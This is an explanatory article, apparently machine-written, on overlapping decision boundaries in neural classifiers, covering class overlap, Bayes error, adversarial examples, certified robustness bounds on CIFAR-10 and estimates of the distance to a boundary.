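# Overlapping decision boundaries in neural classifiers and their role in vulnerability

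## What does it mean for decision boundaries to overlap?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, one label from a fixed list. A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose numerical settings are learned from labelled examples. One can picture every possible input as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the input (3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels). The classifier gives every point in this space a label. A patch of points with the same label is called a decision region, and the surfaces where regions with different labels meet are decision boundaries.

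A change too small to notice can make a neural classifier mislabel an input it had labeled correctly, and a picture that belongs to none of the classes still receives one of their labels. An informal explanation is that the decision boundaries of different classes overlap, and that inputs in the overlap get unreliable labels. Whether this explanation holds depends on what is supposed to overlap with what, because "overlapping decision boundaries" has no settled definition.

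### From an input to a label

A network that distinguishes K classes outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and f_k(x) is the logit of class k for the input x. In the usual formal description, given by Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, each layer transforms the previous layer's output, a final stage turns the last internal representation into logits, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

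To read logits as probabilities, one passes them through the softmax formula:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, so its outputs are positive and sum to one. *Some Insights into the Geometry and Training of Neural Networks* (van den Berg, 2016) can therefore treat them as estimates of the probability of each class given the input. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so it doesn't change the predicted label. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the outputs unchanged because the extra factor cancels between numerator and denominator, a property that the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives for linear models. The outputs therefore depend only on the differences between logits.

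A near-tie in the output can have more than one explanation. The same textbook imagines a galaxy with probabilities of 0.10 for elliptical, 0.45 for spiral and 0.45 for irregular. These probabilities could mean that the model cannot tell a spiral from an irregular galaxy or that the galaxy really is something in between, and the output alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Why decision regions cannot overlap

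The decision region of class i contains every input at which f_i is larger than all the other logits. The pairwise boundary between classes i and j is the set where their two logits tie:

B_ij = {x : f_i(x) = f_j(x)}

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to measure boundaries in image classifiers. The difference f_i(x) − f_j(x), called the logit gap, is positive on one side of B_ij and negative on the other. One equation normally removes one dimension, so in an input space of d dimensions the boundary is a surface of dimension d − 1 (*Classification regions of deep neural networks*, 2017). The boundary is a curve when the input space is a plane, and a 3,071-dimensional surface for the small images above.

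Decision regions cannot overlap, however tangled their borders, because an input x in the regions of both i and j would need f_i(x) to be both greater and less than f_j(x). Every input off the boundary therefore gets exactly one label. The only exceptions are ties, which *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) handles by defining the prediction as the set of all classes whose output is maximal. This set has one member inside a decision region and two or more on a boundary, where software usually returns whichever tied class comes first in its list.

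Computer arithmetic can blur a decision boundary slightly. Graphics processors may add the terms of a long sum in a different order on each run, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) found that this can shift the boundary of a simple linear classifier but cannot change the label of an input far enough from the boundary. The experiment used deviations of at most a few billionths, so the overlap is very thin.

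Parts of B_ij don separate predicted labels, because classes i and j can tie while another class is more probable. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* therefore restricts the decision boundary to the parts where the tied classes are more probable than all others. Lee and colleagues define the boundary between i and j as the set of points where arbitrarily small moves can switch the label between i and j, which excludes these ties. They define the boundary of the whole classifier as the union of these boundaries over all pairs of classes.

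### Three classes in the plane

A small example makes all this concrete. Let an input have two coordinates, (x, y), and let three classes A, B and C have the logits

f_A = x, f_B = y, f_C = −x − y.

A and B tie on the line y = x. Their shared logit, x, is at least as large as C's, −2x, only where x ≥ 0, so the border between A and B is the ray from the origin through (1, 1). On the other half of the line, A and B still tie, but C has a higher logit. At (−1, −1), for instance, C's logit is 2 and theirs is −1, so C's softmax probability is about 91%. By the same calculation, the border between A and C is the ray from the origin through (1, −2), and the border between B and C is the ray from the origin through (−2, 1).

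The three rays meet at the origin, where all logits are zero and softmax gives each class 1/3. A place where three or more regions meet is called a junction. The point (2, 2) is on the border between A and B, and softmax gives A, B and C about 0.499, 0.499 and 0.001 there. The nearest point of C's region is the origin, about 2.8 away. At (0.1, 0.05), the label is A with a probability of only 37%, and the regions of B and C are about 0.04 and 0.11 away. A low top score can therefore occur near one other class's region or near two, and the label alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

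For K classes to meet at a point, all K logits must be equal there. This requires K − 1 equations, f_1 = f_2, f_2 = f_3, and so on up to f_(K−1) = f_K, which together imply every other pairwise tie. If the equations are independent, each removes one dimension, so a junction of K classes in a d-dimensional input space has dimension d − (K − 1). In the plane, three classes therefore meet at a single point. Four classes meet there only by coincidence, because three equations in two unknowns would have to hold at once. Some pairs of classes may not meet at all. In a four-class example in the astronomy textbook, two of the classes share no border because one of the other two has a higher logit wherever they tie.

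High-dimensional inputs leave far more room for boundaries to meet. If a network that classifies images of 3,072 numbers has a junction of ten classes, the junction would have 3,063 dimensions. It would still have zero volume, as every ordinary boundary does, so a photograph will almost never lie exactly on it, but how close the photograph comes could matter.

### Five things people call overlap

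The phrase "overlapping decision boundaries" literally refers to junctions, the points that several boundaries share. Authors who write about overlap mostly mean something else, and they don't all mean the same thing.

Sometimes classes overlap in the data itself, meaning that the same input, or nearly the same input, can truly belong to more than one class. For example, ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, has a class "tusker" (any animal with tusks) as well as the classes "African elephant" and "Indian elephant". *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) treats every African elephant as a tusker, so it accepts "tusker" as a correct answer for a picture labelled "African elephant". It doesn't accept the reverse, because a tusker might be a boar. This kind of overlap sets a minimum error for any classifier, called the Bayes error.

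Boundaries can also overlap in the sense that several lie close to one input, so that short moves in different directions reach different classes. Paiton and colleagues count the different classes they find when searching for the nearest boundary in 50 mutually perpendicular directions around a test photograph. A junction near the input guarantees that several boundaries are close, but boundaries can also pass close to the input on different sides without meeting nearby.

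Regions actually overlap only in joint acceptance, where each class has its own membership test and an input passes more than one. A classifier that assigns each input only to its highest-scoring class cannot produce this overlap, so joint acceptance requires a different kind of output.

Two classes overlap in feature space, the space of a network's internal activations (usually those of the layer before the output), when their inputs have close or partly shared representations. One way this can happen is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so changing one feature affects others. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), attacks on classifiers exploit this interference. The decision regions are still disjoint, because the logits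 are functions of the activations and the argument about ties therefore applies in feature space as it does in input space.

Finally, the network's region for one class may overlap the region that people would assign to another. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) describes this overlap geometrically as the volume between the network's actual boundary and that of an imagined perfect classifier, which runs exactly midway between two classes of images. In the plane example, suppose people label an input A whenever y is less than x + 0.2. The network labels (2, 2.1) as B, but people label it A.

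These senses are logically separate, as that last model shows. It assumes a minimum distance between classes and explicitly excludes images that could belong to two classes. The classes therefore don't overlap in the data, but the misplaced volume still exists.

A decision boundary belongs to a particular trained model, not to the task. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (Singh, Keane and Pakrashi, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary university that has ten equally accurate admissions models. Five accept a certain applicant and five reject him, but all ten accept another applicant whose grade average is 0.01 higher. The models disagree about the first applicant, and accuracy gives no reason to choose among them, but no single model's regions overlap.

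### When each class has its own threshold

The highest-score rule is a convention. Van den Berg gives it alongside a second possible definition, in which a class's decision region contains all inputs where the probability of that class reaches some threshold τ. Regions defined this way can overlap, and they can leave gaps. Softmax probabilities sum to one, so at most 1/τ classes can reach the threshold at the same input, and the regions can't overlap if τ is above one half.

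Independent outputs remove this limit. They are usually computed with the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−f_k(x))), which turns each logit into a number between 0 and 1 without reference to the others. Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, replace softmax with K sigmoids, each trained on its own yes-or-no task, so that the network can return "none of the above". For two classes, Duch (2018), in *Coloring black boxes*, plots the pair of outputs in a square. Clear members of the classes gather at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), inputs from overlapping regions may come close to (1, 1), and inputs that the network doesn't recognise lie near (0, 0). Two softmax outputs must sum to one, so they can't reach (1, 1) or (0, 0).

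In the earlier plane example, each class could accept every input where its logit exceeds 1, meaning its sigmoid is above 0.73.

| Input | Logits of A, B, C | Softmax | Highest-score label | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | three-way tie | none |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.450, 0.450, 0.100 | tie of A and B | none |
| (2, 2) | 2, 2, −4 | 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 | tie of A and B | A and B |
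| (2, 1.8) | 2, 1.8, −3.8 | 0.549, 0.449, 0.002 | A | A and B |
| (−1, −1) | −1, −1, 2 | 0.045, 0.045, 0.909 | C | C |

The point (2, 1.8) has one label under the highest-score rule and two under separate thresholds. Separate thresholds also make the result depend on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Adding 1 to all three logits at (0.5, 0.5) leaves the softmax values unchanged, but A and B then both accept the input. The inputs that no class accepts fill a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (1, −2) and (−2, 1), one on each boundary ray, and the overlaps are wedges that open outwards from those corners. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 shrinks the triangle to the origin and enlarges the wedges, so how much the classes overlap in this sense depends partly on the threshold the designer chooses.

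Some classifiers are designed to allow overlap. In *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection*, Wang and Qiao (2022) fit one acceptance region per class and return the set of classes whose regions contain the input. If the set has more than one class, the input is ambiguous, and if it is empty, the input is marked as an outlier. Always returning all K classes would avoid errors but would be useless, so they minimise the expected size of the set while keeping the error rate of each class below a chosen limit.

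Other systems remove the overlap at the last step. *DOC* (2017) describes a text classifier with one sigmoid and one threshold per class. It rejects an input when every output falls below its threshold and otherwise returns the class with the highest output, so the user never learns when two classes passed. A similar rule appears in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020), which studies classifiers that may decline to answer. Before applying the rule, the researchers found that very little of the data fell into more than one class's raw set. This is some evidence that joint acceptance is uncommon, but not strong evidence. The researchers attribute the result mainly to a softmax normalisation of the outputs, and the measurement weights each region by how often data fall there, so large overlaps among inputs unlike the data would barely register.

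### Attacks, radii and accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. In Burfitt and colleagues' purely geometric definition, a is an adversarial example for x if the network gives them different labels and the distance between them is at most ε. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change an attacker may make. This definition doesn't refer to the true class, so it describes a mistake only if the classifier labeled x correctly and the change is too small to alter what the input shows.

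Two measures of distance are standard. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a radius of ε in ℓ∞ lets an attacker shift every pixel by up to ε at once. In the plane example, (2, 1.8) is labeled A, whose logit exceeds B's by 0.2. The nearest boundary point is (1.9, 1.9), which is 0.14 away in ℓ2 and 0.1 away in ℓ∞. The two measures differ much more for images, where a shift of ε in each of 3,072 coordinates has an ℓ∞ length of ε but an ℓ2 length of about 55ε.

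Attackers usually find such changes with calculus. The fast gradient sign method, which Burfitt and colleagues use, calculates whether raising or lowering each coordinate would increase the loss (the penalty that training is meant to reduce), then moves each coordinate by ε in that direction. At (2, 1.8) with ε = 0.15, this lowers x and raises y, giving (1.85, 1.95), which the network labels B.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within the radius. A better attack can only lower this figure, so it may overstate the network's robustness. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs proven to keep the correct label under every change within the radius. If A is the correct label for (2, 1.8), the proof is short. Moving each coordinate by at most ε changes the gap x − y by at most 2ε, so A stays ahead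 of B for every ε below 0.1. A's gap over C is 5.8 and changes by at most 3ε, so A stays ahead of C in that range too. Deep networks need far more elaborate bounds, which often fail to certify inputs that no known attack can break.

A classifier can mislabel an input under attack either because it already mislabelled the original input or because a decision boundary passes within ε of it. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves a similar statistical result, that the excess error under attack is comparable to the ordinary excess error plus a term for susceptibility near the boundary. Adversarial training aims to reduce the second term by generating new attacks on the current inputs at every training step and training the network to label the results correctly.

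An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data, often one that belongs to none of the known classes. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) defines it more narrowly, as an input from a distribution whose labels do not occur among the training labels. Wang and Qiao give the example of a new virus strain shown to a classifier trained only on old strains. The highest-score rule labels it as an old strain, because the decision regions and their boundaries fill the whole input space. Since softmax probabilities must sum to one, as *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) points out, that label can have a high probability.

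## Do the classes overlap in the data itself?

If the same input can belong to either of two classes, a classifier that always gives it one label will sometimes be wrong, however well it is trained. Class overlap in the data could therefore explain some unreliable labels without any fault in the network. Researchers disagree about how much overlap there is. The main test case is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and planes. Distances between the images suggest that the classes are far apart, but one estimate based on probability densities implies that no classifier could be both correct and robust on about a third of the images.

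### The lowest error any classifier can reach

Let p(k|x) be the probability that an input x belongs to class k. The best choice at x is the most probable class, which is wrong with probability 1 − max_k p(k|x). The average of this quantity over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur, is the Bayes error:

Bayes error = E[1 − max_k p(k|x)]

Suppose that 70% of the photographs that look exactly like x show cats and 30% show dogs. A classifier that answers "cat" is wrong on 30% of them, and any other answer does worse. *BOLT* (2025) gives an equivalent formula for the Bayes error, 1 − ∫ max_k π_k p_k(x) dx, where p_k(x) is the density of inputs within class k and π_k is the share of all inputs that belong to that class. This integral is hard to compute for high-dimensional inputs even when the densities are known, and for photographs nobody knows them.

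Suppose each input is a single number and two classes, A and B, are equally common. A's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred at −1 and B's follow one centred at +1, both with variance 1. The curves cross at 0, so the best rule is to choose A below 0 and B above it. An input from B falls below 0 when it is more than one standard deviation under its mean, which happens 15.9% of the time. The same holds for A by symmetry, so the Bayes error is 15.9%. The curves overlap everywhere, but the class is most uncertain near 0. The odds in favour of B at input x are exp(2x) to 1, so the probability of B is 50% at 0, 73% at 0.5 and 98% at 2.

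An attacker can enlarge the overlap by moving inputs from each class towards the other. If each input can move by up to 0.5, the attacker can raise every input from A by 0.5 and lower every input from B by 0.5. The classes then form two bell curves centred at −0.5 and +0.5, with a Bayes error of 30.9%, so no classifier can have a lower error under attack. The old rule, with its boundary at 0, has exactly this error, because the attacker can cause mistakes only on inputs that start on the wrong side or within 0.5 of the boundary. If inputs can move by up to 1, the attacker can make the two classes identical, and no rule is better than guessing.

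Suppose instead that there is a gap between the classes, with A's inputs spread evenly between −2 and −1 and B's between 1 and 2. The Bayes error is zero, and a boundary at 0 gives the right answer under every attack with a radius below 1. In general, an attacker with radius ε can turn two inputs into the same input only if they start at most 2ε apart, so zero robust error is possible whenever the gap is wider than 2ε. Once the radius exceeds half the gap, some errors become unavoidable, even though no input was ambiguous before the attack.

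| Attack radius ε | Lowest possible error, bell curves centred at ±1 | Lowest possible error, classes with a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 46.0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 50.0% | 20.0% |

### Distances between classes in real datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images have such a gap. They call a data distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They searched each of four image datasets for the closest pair of differently labelled images, using the ℓ∞ distance with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The datasets included MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes).

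| Dataset | Usual attack radius ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is larger than 2ε. In CIFAR-10, an attacker with the usual radius can make two images identical if they start no more than 0.062 apart, but the closest training images with different labels are more than three times that far apart.

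There were a few exceptions. SVHN contained one image that appeared twice with different labels and one very noisy image. The distance of 0.094 holds after removing these three examples out of 73,257. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues then prove that an r-separated distribution always allows a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. An image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, then by the triangle inequality it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. Moving an input changes each distance by no more than the size of the move, so a robust classifier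 can come from a smooth function. As a proof of concept, the researchers built neural networks that were accurate and robust on some of the datasets.

The theorem covers every image that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that any closer pairs must be too rare to appear in the test sets. The proof also relies on the distance to every possible cat, while a real classifier has only the training cats. A new photograph of a cat could be 0.30 from the nearest training cat and 0.25 from the nearest training dog. This would be consistent with the measured separation, but a classifier that copied the label of the nearest training image would mislabel it. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training. The most robust methods they tested did much better on training images than on test images, and dropout,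 which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed the difference for two of them.

### The best possible classifier for a given dataset

A minimum distance shows whether any conflict exists but not how much error the conflicts cause. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) compute the lowest error rate any classifier could have on a given dataset against a given attacker.

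An example's neighbourhood is the set of inputs that the attacker can reach from it. If the neighbourhoods of two differently labelled examples share a point, the attacker can move either example there, and no classifier can always be right about both. Dai and colleagues collect these conflicts in a conflict hypergraph, a graph whose edges can join any number of vertices. Each vertex is a labelled example, and a hyperedge joins a set of examples if their labels are all different and some point lies in all of their neighbourhoods.

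The classifier may answer at random, for instance "cat" with probability 0.6 and "dog" with probability 0.4. Let q_v be the probability that it is right about example v after the worst possible attack, and let p_v be the share of that example in the dataset. At a point that several neighbourhoods share, the probabilities of all the answers sum to one. The q values of the examples in a hyperedge therefore cannot add up to more than 1. Dai and colleagues prove that a classifier exists for every set of non-negative q values that meets these limits. Finding the best one is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the constraints are all linear:

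maximise Σ_v p_v q_v

subject to q_v ≥ 0 for every example v, and Σ_(v in e) q_v ≤ 1 for every hyperedge e.

Each single example also counts as a hyperedge, which keeps q_v from exceeding 1. The lowest possible error is one minus the maximum.

Dai and colleagues use three examples from three classes to show why it matters whether all the neighbourhoods meet. The examples are equally common and sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and an attacker can move each one by up to ε in straight-line distance. If the sides are between about 1.73ε and 2ε long, every two neighbourhoods overlap but no point belongs to all three. The classifier can then choose at random between the two possible labels in each overlap, which makes every q equal to 1/2 and the error 1/2. With shorter sides, all three neighbourhoods share a point, so the three q values can sum to at most 1 and the lowest possible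 error rises to 2/3. The three-way overlap matters here only because no example has more than half of the total weight. Without randomness, a classifier could protect only one of the three examples in either arrangement.

The full calculation quickly becomes too large. With 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, CIFAR-10 has about 10^37 potential hyperedges. Dai and colleagues therefore solved the exact problem only for three classes at a time, with 1,000 images each, and computed upper and lower bounds for ten classes. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10's planes, birds and ships with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, its error did not fall much below 0.6 at a radius where the optimal error was close to 0. They interpret this gap as a failure to fit the training data. Overlap between the classes cannot explain it, because the optimal error already takes every overlap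 into account.

They found a similar discrepancy for certified models. The best certified CIFAR-10 model on a public leaderboard had an error of 0.6 at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, and the best MNIST model had an error of 0.27 at a radius of 1.52, while the lower bound was 0 in both cases. The CIFAR-10 figure has hardly changed since 2019, when *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues) certified 40% of test images at this radius, which is an error of 0.6. The most recent result, from *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026), is 40.5%. Some of the gap between real models and the optimum is expected, because the optimal classifier may know the label of every example in advance and real models face new images.

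For ten classes, Dai and colleagues compared a bound that used only pairs of conflicting examples with bounds that also used sets of three and four. At an ℓ2 radius of 3, CIFAR-10 had about 3 million three-way overlaps and 10 million four-way overlaps, but including them did not change the bound. One possible reason is that the best solution already sets q to zero for one of the examples in a three-way overlap, which leaves the other two with only their pairwise limit. In the three-class experiments, three-way overlaps began to matter only when the lowest possible error was above 0.4. At ordinary radii, overlaps among three or more classes therefore seem to limit robustness little more than pairwise overlaps already do. These results do not cover junctions in a trained network, which can put its boundaries where the data do not require them.

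### A proposed ceiling on certified accuracy

Zhang and Sun (2024) reach a different conclusion in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They calculate that no classifier can have a certified robust accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, or about 0.008. Twice this radius is less than a thirteenth of the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues found between differently labelled training images, so the training images contain no conflicts at this radius. The 32.5% of supposedly unavoidable errors must therefore come from how Zhang and Sun fill in the space between the images.

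They estimate the density of each class with kernel density estimation, which puts a smooth bump on every training image and averages the bumps. They then convolve each density, spreading it evenly over the attacker's neighbourhood. They reason that a robust classifier must give an example's label to every point near it, so examples from different classes can require conflicting labels for the same point. They prove that this spreading can never lower the Bayes error. On Moons, an artificial dataset with two crescent-shaped classes and known densities, it raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% at a radius of 0.15.

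To calculate the ceiling, Zhang and Sun then assign every point to its most probable class after the spreading. They count an input as an unavoidable error if it lies within the attack radius of points assigned to different classes. For all other inputs, they add the ordinary chance of a wrong label.

The networks they trained had certified accuracy below the ceiling on all four datasets, though on Moons it came within 1.5 percentage points. They also point to the field's slow progress on CIFAR-10, where the best certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to only 62.84% in 2023.

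That history leaves out a different kind of certificate, randomised smoothing. The smoothed classifier labels many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class wins a share p_A of the copies and the runner-up a share p_B, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the function that converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and only two classes in play, a radius of 0.435 requires about 96% of the noisy copies to agree. In practice the shares are estimates from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty.

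An ℓ2 radius of 0.435 covers every change that an ℓ∞ attacker with radius 2/255 can make to a CIFAR-10 image. By this conversion, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of the CIFAR-10 test set in 2019, which is above the ceiling of 67.49% that Zhang and Sun published five years later. The margin is about one and a half times the sampling error for 10,000 test images. Later results are higher. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) assign a noisy image to the class that gives it the highest likelihood under an image-generating model. They certified 70.7% at the larger ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but on only 512 images, so the sampling error is about two points. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 78.2% at the same radius. Their figure relies on an estimate of how fast the network's internal representation can change near each image, so it isn't a strict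 proof.

Deterministic certificates, which involve no sampling, have not passed the ceiling. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reaches 64.43% at 2/255 by training a network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained "teacher". The same network keeps 70.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. The gap is much wider for the teacher, which classified 73.26% of test images correctly under AutoAttack but could be certified on only 1.2% of the 500 images De Palma gave the verifier. Slow progress in certified accuracy may therefore reflect how hard it is to prove things about networks, and it is weak evidence for an explanation based on class overlap.

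The formula behind the ceiling can also overstate the unavoidable error, because it uses the attack radius twice, first to spread the classes and then to rule out inputs near the resulting border. For the two bell curves centred at ±1 and a radius of 0.5, it gives an unavoidable error of 31.6%, but a boundary at 0 achieves 30.9%. For the classes with a gap of 2 and a radius of 0.9, it gives 13.6%, but a boundary at 0 makes no errors. The ceiling can therefore be too low even when the densities are exactly right. Together with the smoothing results, this is good reason not to treat 67.49% as a limit.

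### Why distances and densities give different answers

The classes may still overlap even though this ceiling fails, because a finite sample can look separated even when the classes overlap heavily. For example, we can add 3,071 coordinates of independent random noise with variance 1 to the earlier example of bell curves centred at ±1, so that each input has as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image. The noise has the same distribution in both classes, so it carries no information about the label. The Bayes error is still 15.9%, and the lowest error under an ℓ∞ attack with radius 0.5 is still 30.9%.

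However, two inputs are close in ℓ∞ only if they nearly agree in every coordinate. In a sample of 50,000 such inputs, the smallest distance between members of different classes would be about 3.8, more than seven times the attack radius. The ratio for CIFAR-10 is just under seven. The conflict hypergraph of this sample would contain no conflicts, and the linear program would give a lowest possible error of 0. A classifier could reach 0 error on those 50,000 inputs by memorising them, but its error on new inputs would be at least 30.9%.

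The example shows that minimum distances within a dataset cannot rule out a high Bayes error. It doesn't imply that CIFAR-10 has one, because photographs are much more orderly than random noise. The measurements of Yang and colleagues and the optimum of Dai and colleagues better support the narrower claim that conflicts between the given labels do not prevent a network from fitting these particular images robustly, although current training methods do not fully achieve even that.

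Density estimates can instead overstate overlap. Wider bumps in a kernel density estimate make the estimated classes overlap more. In 3,072 dimensions, 5,000 images per class leave nearly all of the space empty, and the estimated density there depends mostly on the width and shape of the bumps. Zhang and Sun's method therefore finds overlap where there are no images to confirm it.

Robust classification does not require a perfect gap between classes. Emmanouilidis and colleagues build on an earlier theorem by Pal and colleagues that allows some overlap. If each class has a core region that contains all but a fraction δ of its inputs, and at most a fraction γ of its inputs lie within 2ε of another class's core, then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. For two bell curves with variance 1 centred at −5 and +5, the cores can extend 4 to either side of each centre. With ε = 0.5,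 the theorem then guarantees a robust error below 0.01%, even though the curves overlap everywhere. The important quantity is the share of inputs that fall in or near the overlap, which is hard to infer from a single closest pair of images.

Human labels show ambiguity more directly. In response to the finding that datasets are well separated, Zhang and Sun argue that photography and compression lose information, so some images cannot be labelled with certainty. They give the example of a picture that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. They also cite CIFAR-10H, in which human annotators relabelled CIFAR-10 images, and report that more than a third of the images had no fixed label. Some ambiguity would remain even in a perfect photograph because the classes themselves overlap, as ImageNet's "tusker" and "African elephant" do.

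A single careless answer is enough to put an image among the third without a unanimous label. The Bayes error depends on how strongly the annotators disagree. If 95% of them chose the same class for each disputed image, disagreement on a third of the images would add less than two percentage points to the error. Zhang and Sun estimate the Bayes error at between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. These estimates may include disagreement that arose because an image was unfamiliar or an annotator was inattentive, not because the image fits two classes.

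Whether a disputed label counts as an error also matters for robustness. Under the strictest definition that Zhang and Sun consider, a classifier must agree with every label an image could have, so it is wrong on any image whose label is uncertain. If a third of the images are uncertain, robust accuracy cannot exceed two thirds, even without an attack. Benchmarks instead compare each prediction with one recorded label, and on that measure Chen and colleagues' classifier gets 91.2% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images right.

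Errors under attack are much more common than a Bayes error of 3% to 5% would suggest. The adversarially trained network that De Palma used as a teacher fell from 78.16% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images to 41.62% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Ambiguous images alone cannot account for a 37-point drop. Overlap in the data could explain it only if many images with a clear label lay within the attack radius of an ambiguous one. Neither the distances between dataset images nor the number of disputed labels measures how many do.

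## Why are outputs unreliable near a boundary?

A photograph that everyone would call a cat can still lie close to a decision boundary. Training fits the labels of the example images, but it doesn't force the boundary to stay far from them. The network's confidence doesn't show how close the boundary is, because the distance also depends on how quickly the logits change with the input.

### Estimating the distance to a boundary

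Let g(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x) be the logit gap between the predicted class i and another class j. A small change δ to the input changes the gap to approximately

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ

Here ∇g(x) is the gradient, a list of how fast the gap grows as each coordinate of the input grows. To reach the boundary, the change has to lower the gap by g(x). A change of ℓ2 length r lowers it most by pointing straight against the gradient, which lowers it by r‖∇g(x)‖₂. If each coordinate may instead move by up to ε, the best attack moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction lowers the gap. This lowers the gap by ε‖∇g(x)‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The distances to the boundary are therefore approximately

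ℓ2 distance ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂

ℓ∞ distance ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₁

In the earlier plane example, the gap between A and B at (2, 1.8) is 0.2 and its gradient is (1, −1). The formulas give distances of 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14 and 0.2/2 = 0.1. These are exact because the example's logits are linear.

A classifier can be highly confident about an input that lies close to a decision boundary. Suppose an image has a logit gap of 4 and the gradient of that gap has an ℓ2 norm of 10. With only two classes, softmax gives the predicted class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−4)), or 98%, yet the boundary is only about 0.4 away. If the gradient norm were 1, the probability would be the same but the boundary would be about 4 away. Multiplying all the logits by ten would raise the probability to almost exactly 100% without moving the boundary, because the gap and its gradient would both grow tenfold.

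The ℓ∞ distance can be much smaller. If the gradient is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, its ℓ1 norm is about 554, so the boundary is 0.007 away. That is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise is far less effective, since only about 1/55 of a typical random change points along the gradient. Noise would need an ℓ2 length of about 22 to reach the boundary, changing a typical pixel by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier can therefore label an image correctly under heavy noise and still mislabel it after a change too small to see.

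With more than two classes, one has to repeat the calculation for each alternative and take the smallest result, because the runner-up isn't always the nearest. For example, if the runner-up has a gap of 4 and a gradient norm of 10, it is 0.4 away, but a less probable class with a gap of 6 and a gradient norm of 30 is 0.2 away.

The estimate fails when the gradient changes on the way to the boundary. The gradient norm of 10 might hold only for the first 0.1 of the path, by which point the gap has fallen to 3. If the norm then drops to 1, the boundary along that path is 3.1 away, and if it rises to 100, the boundary is 0.13 away. A guarantee requires a limit on the gradient norm throughout the neighbourhood. If the norm never exceeds L there, the boundary cannot be closer than g(x)/L.

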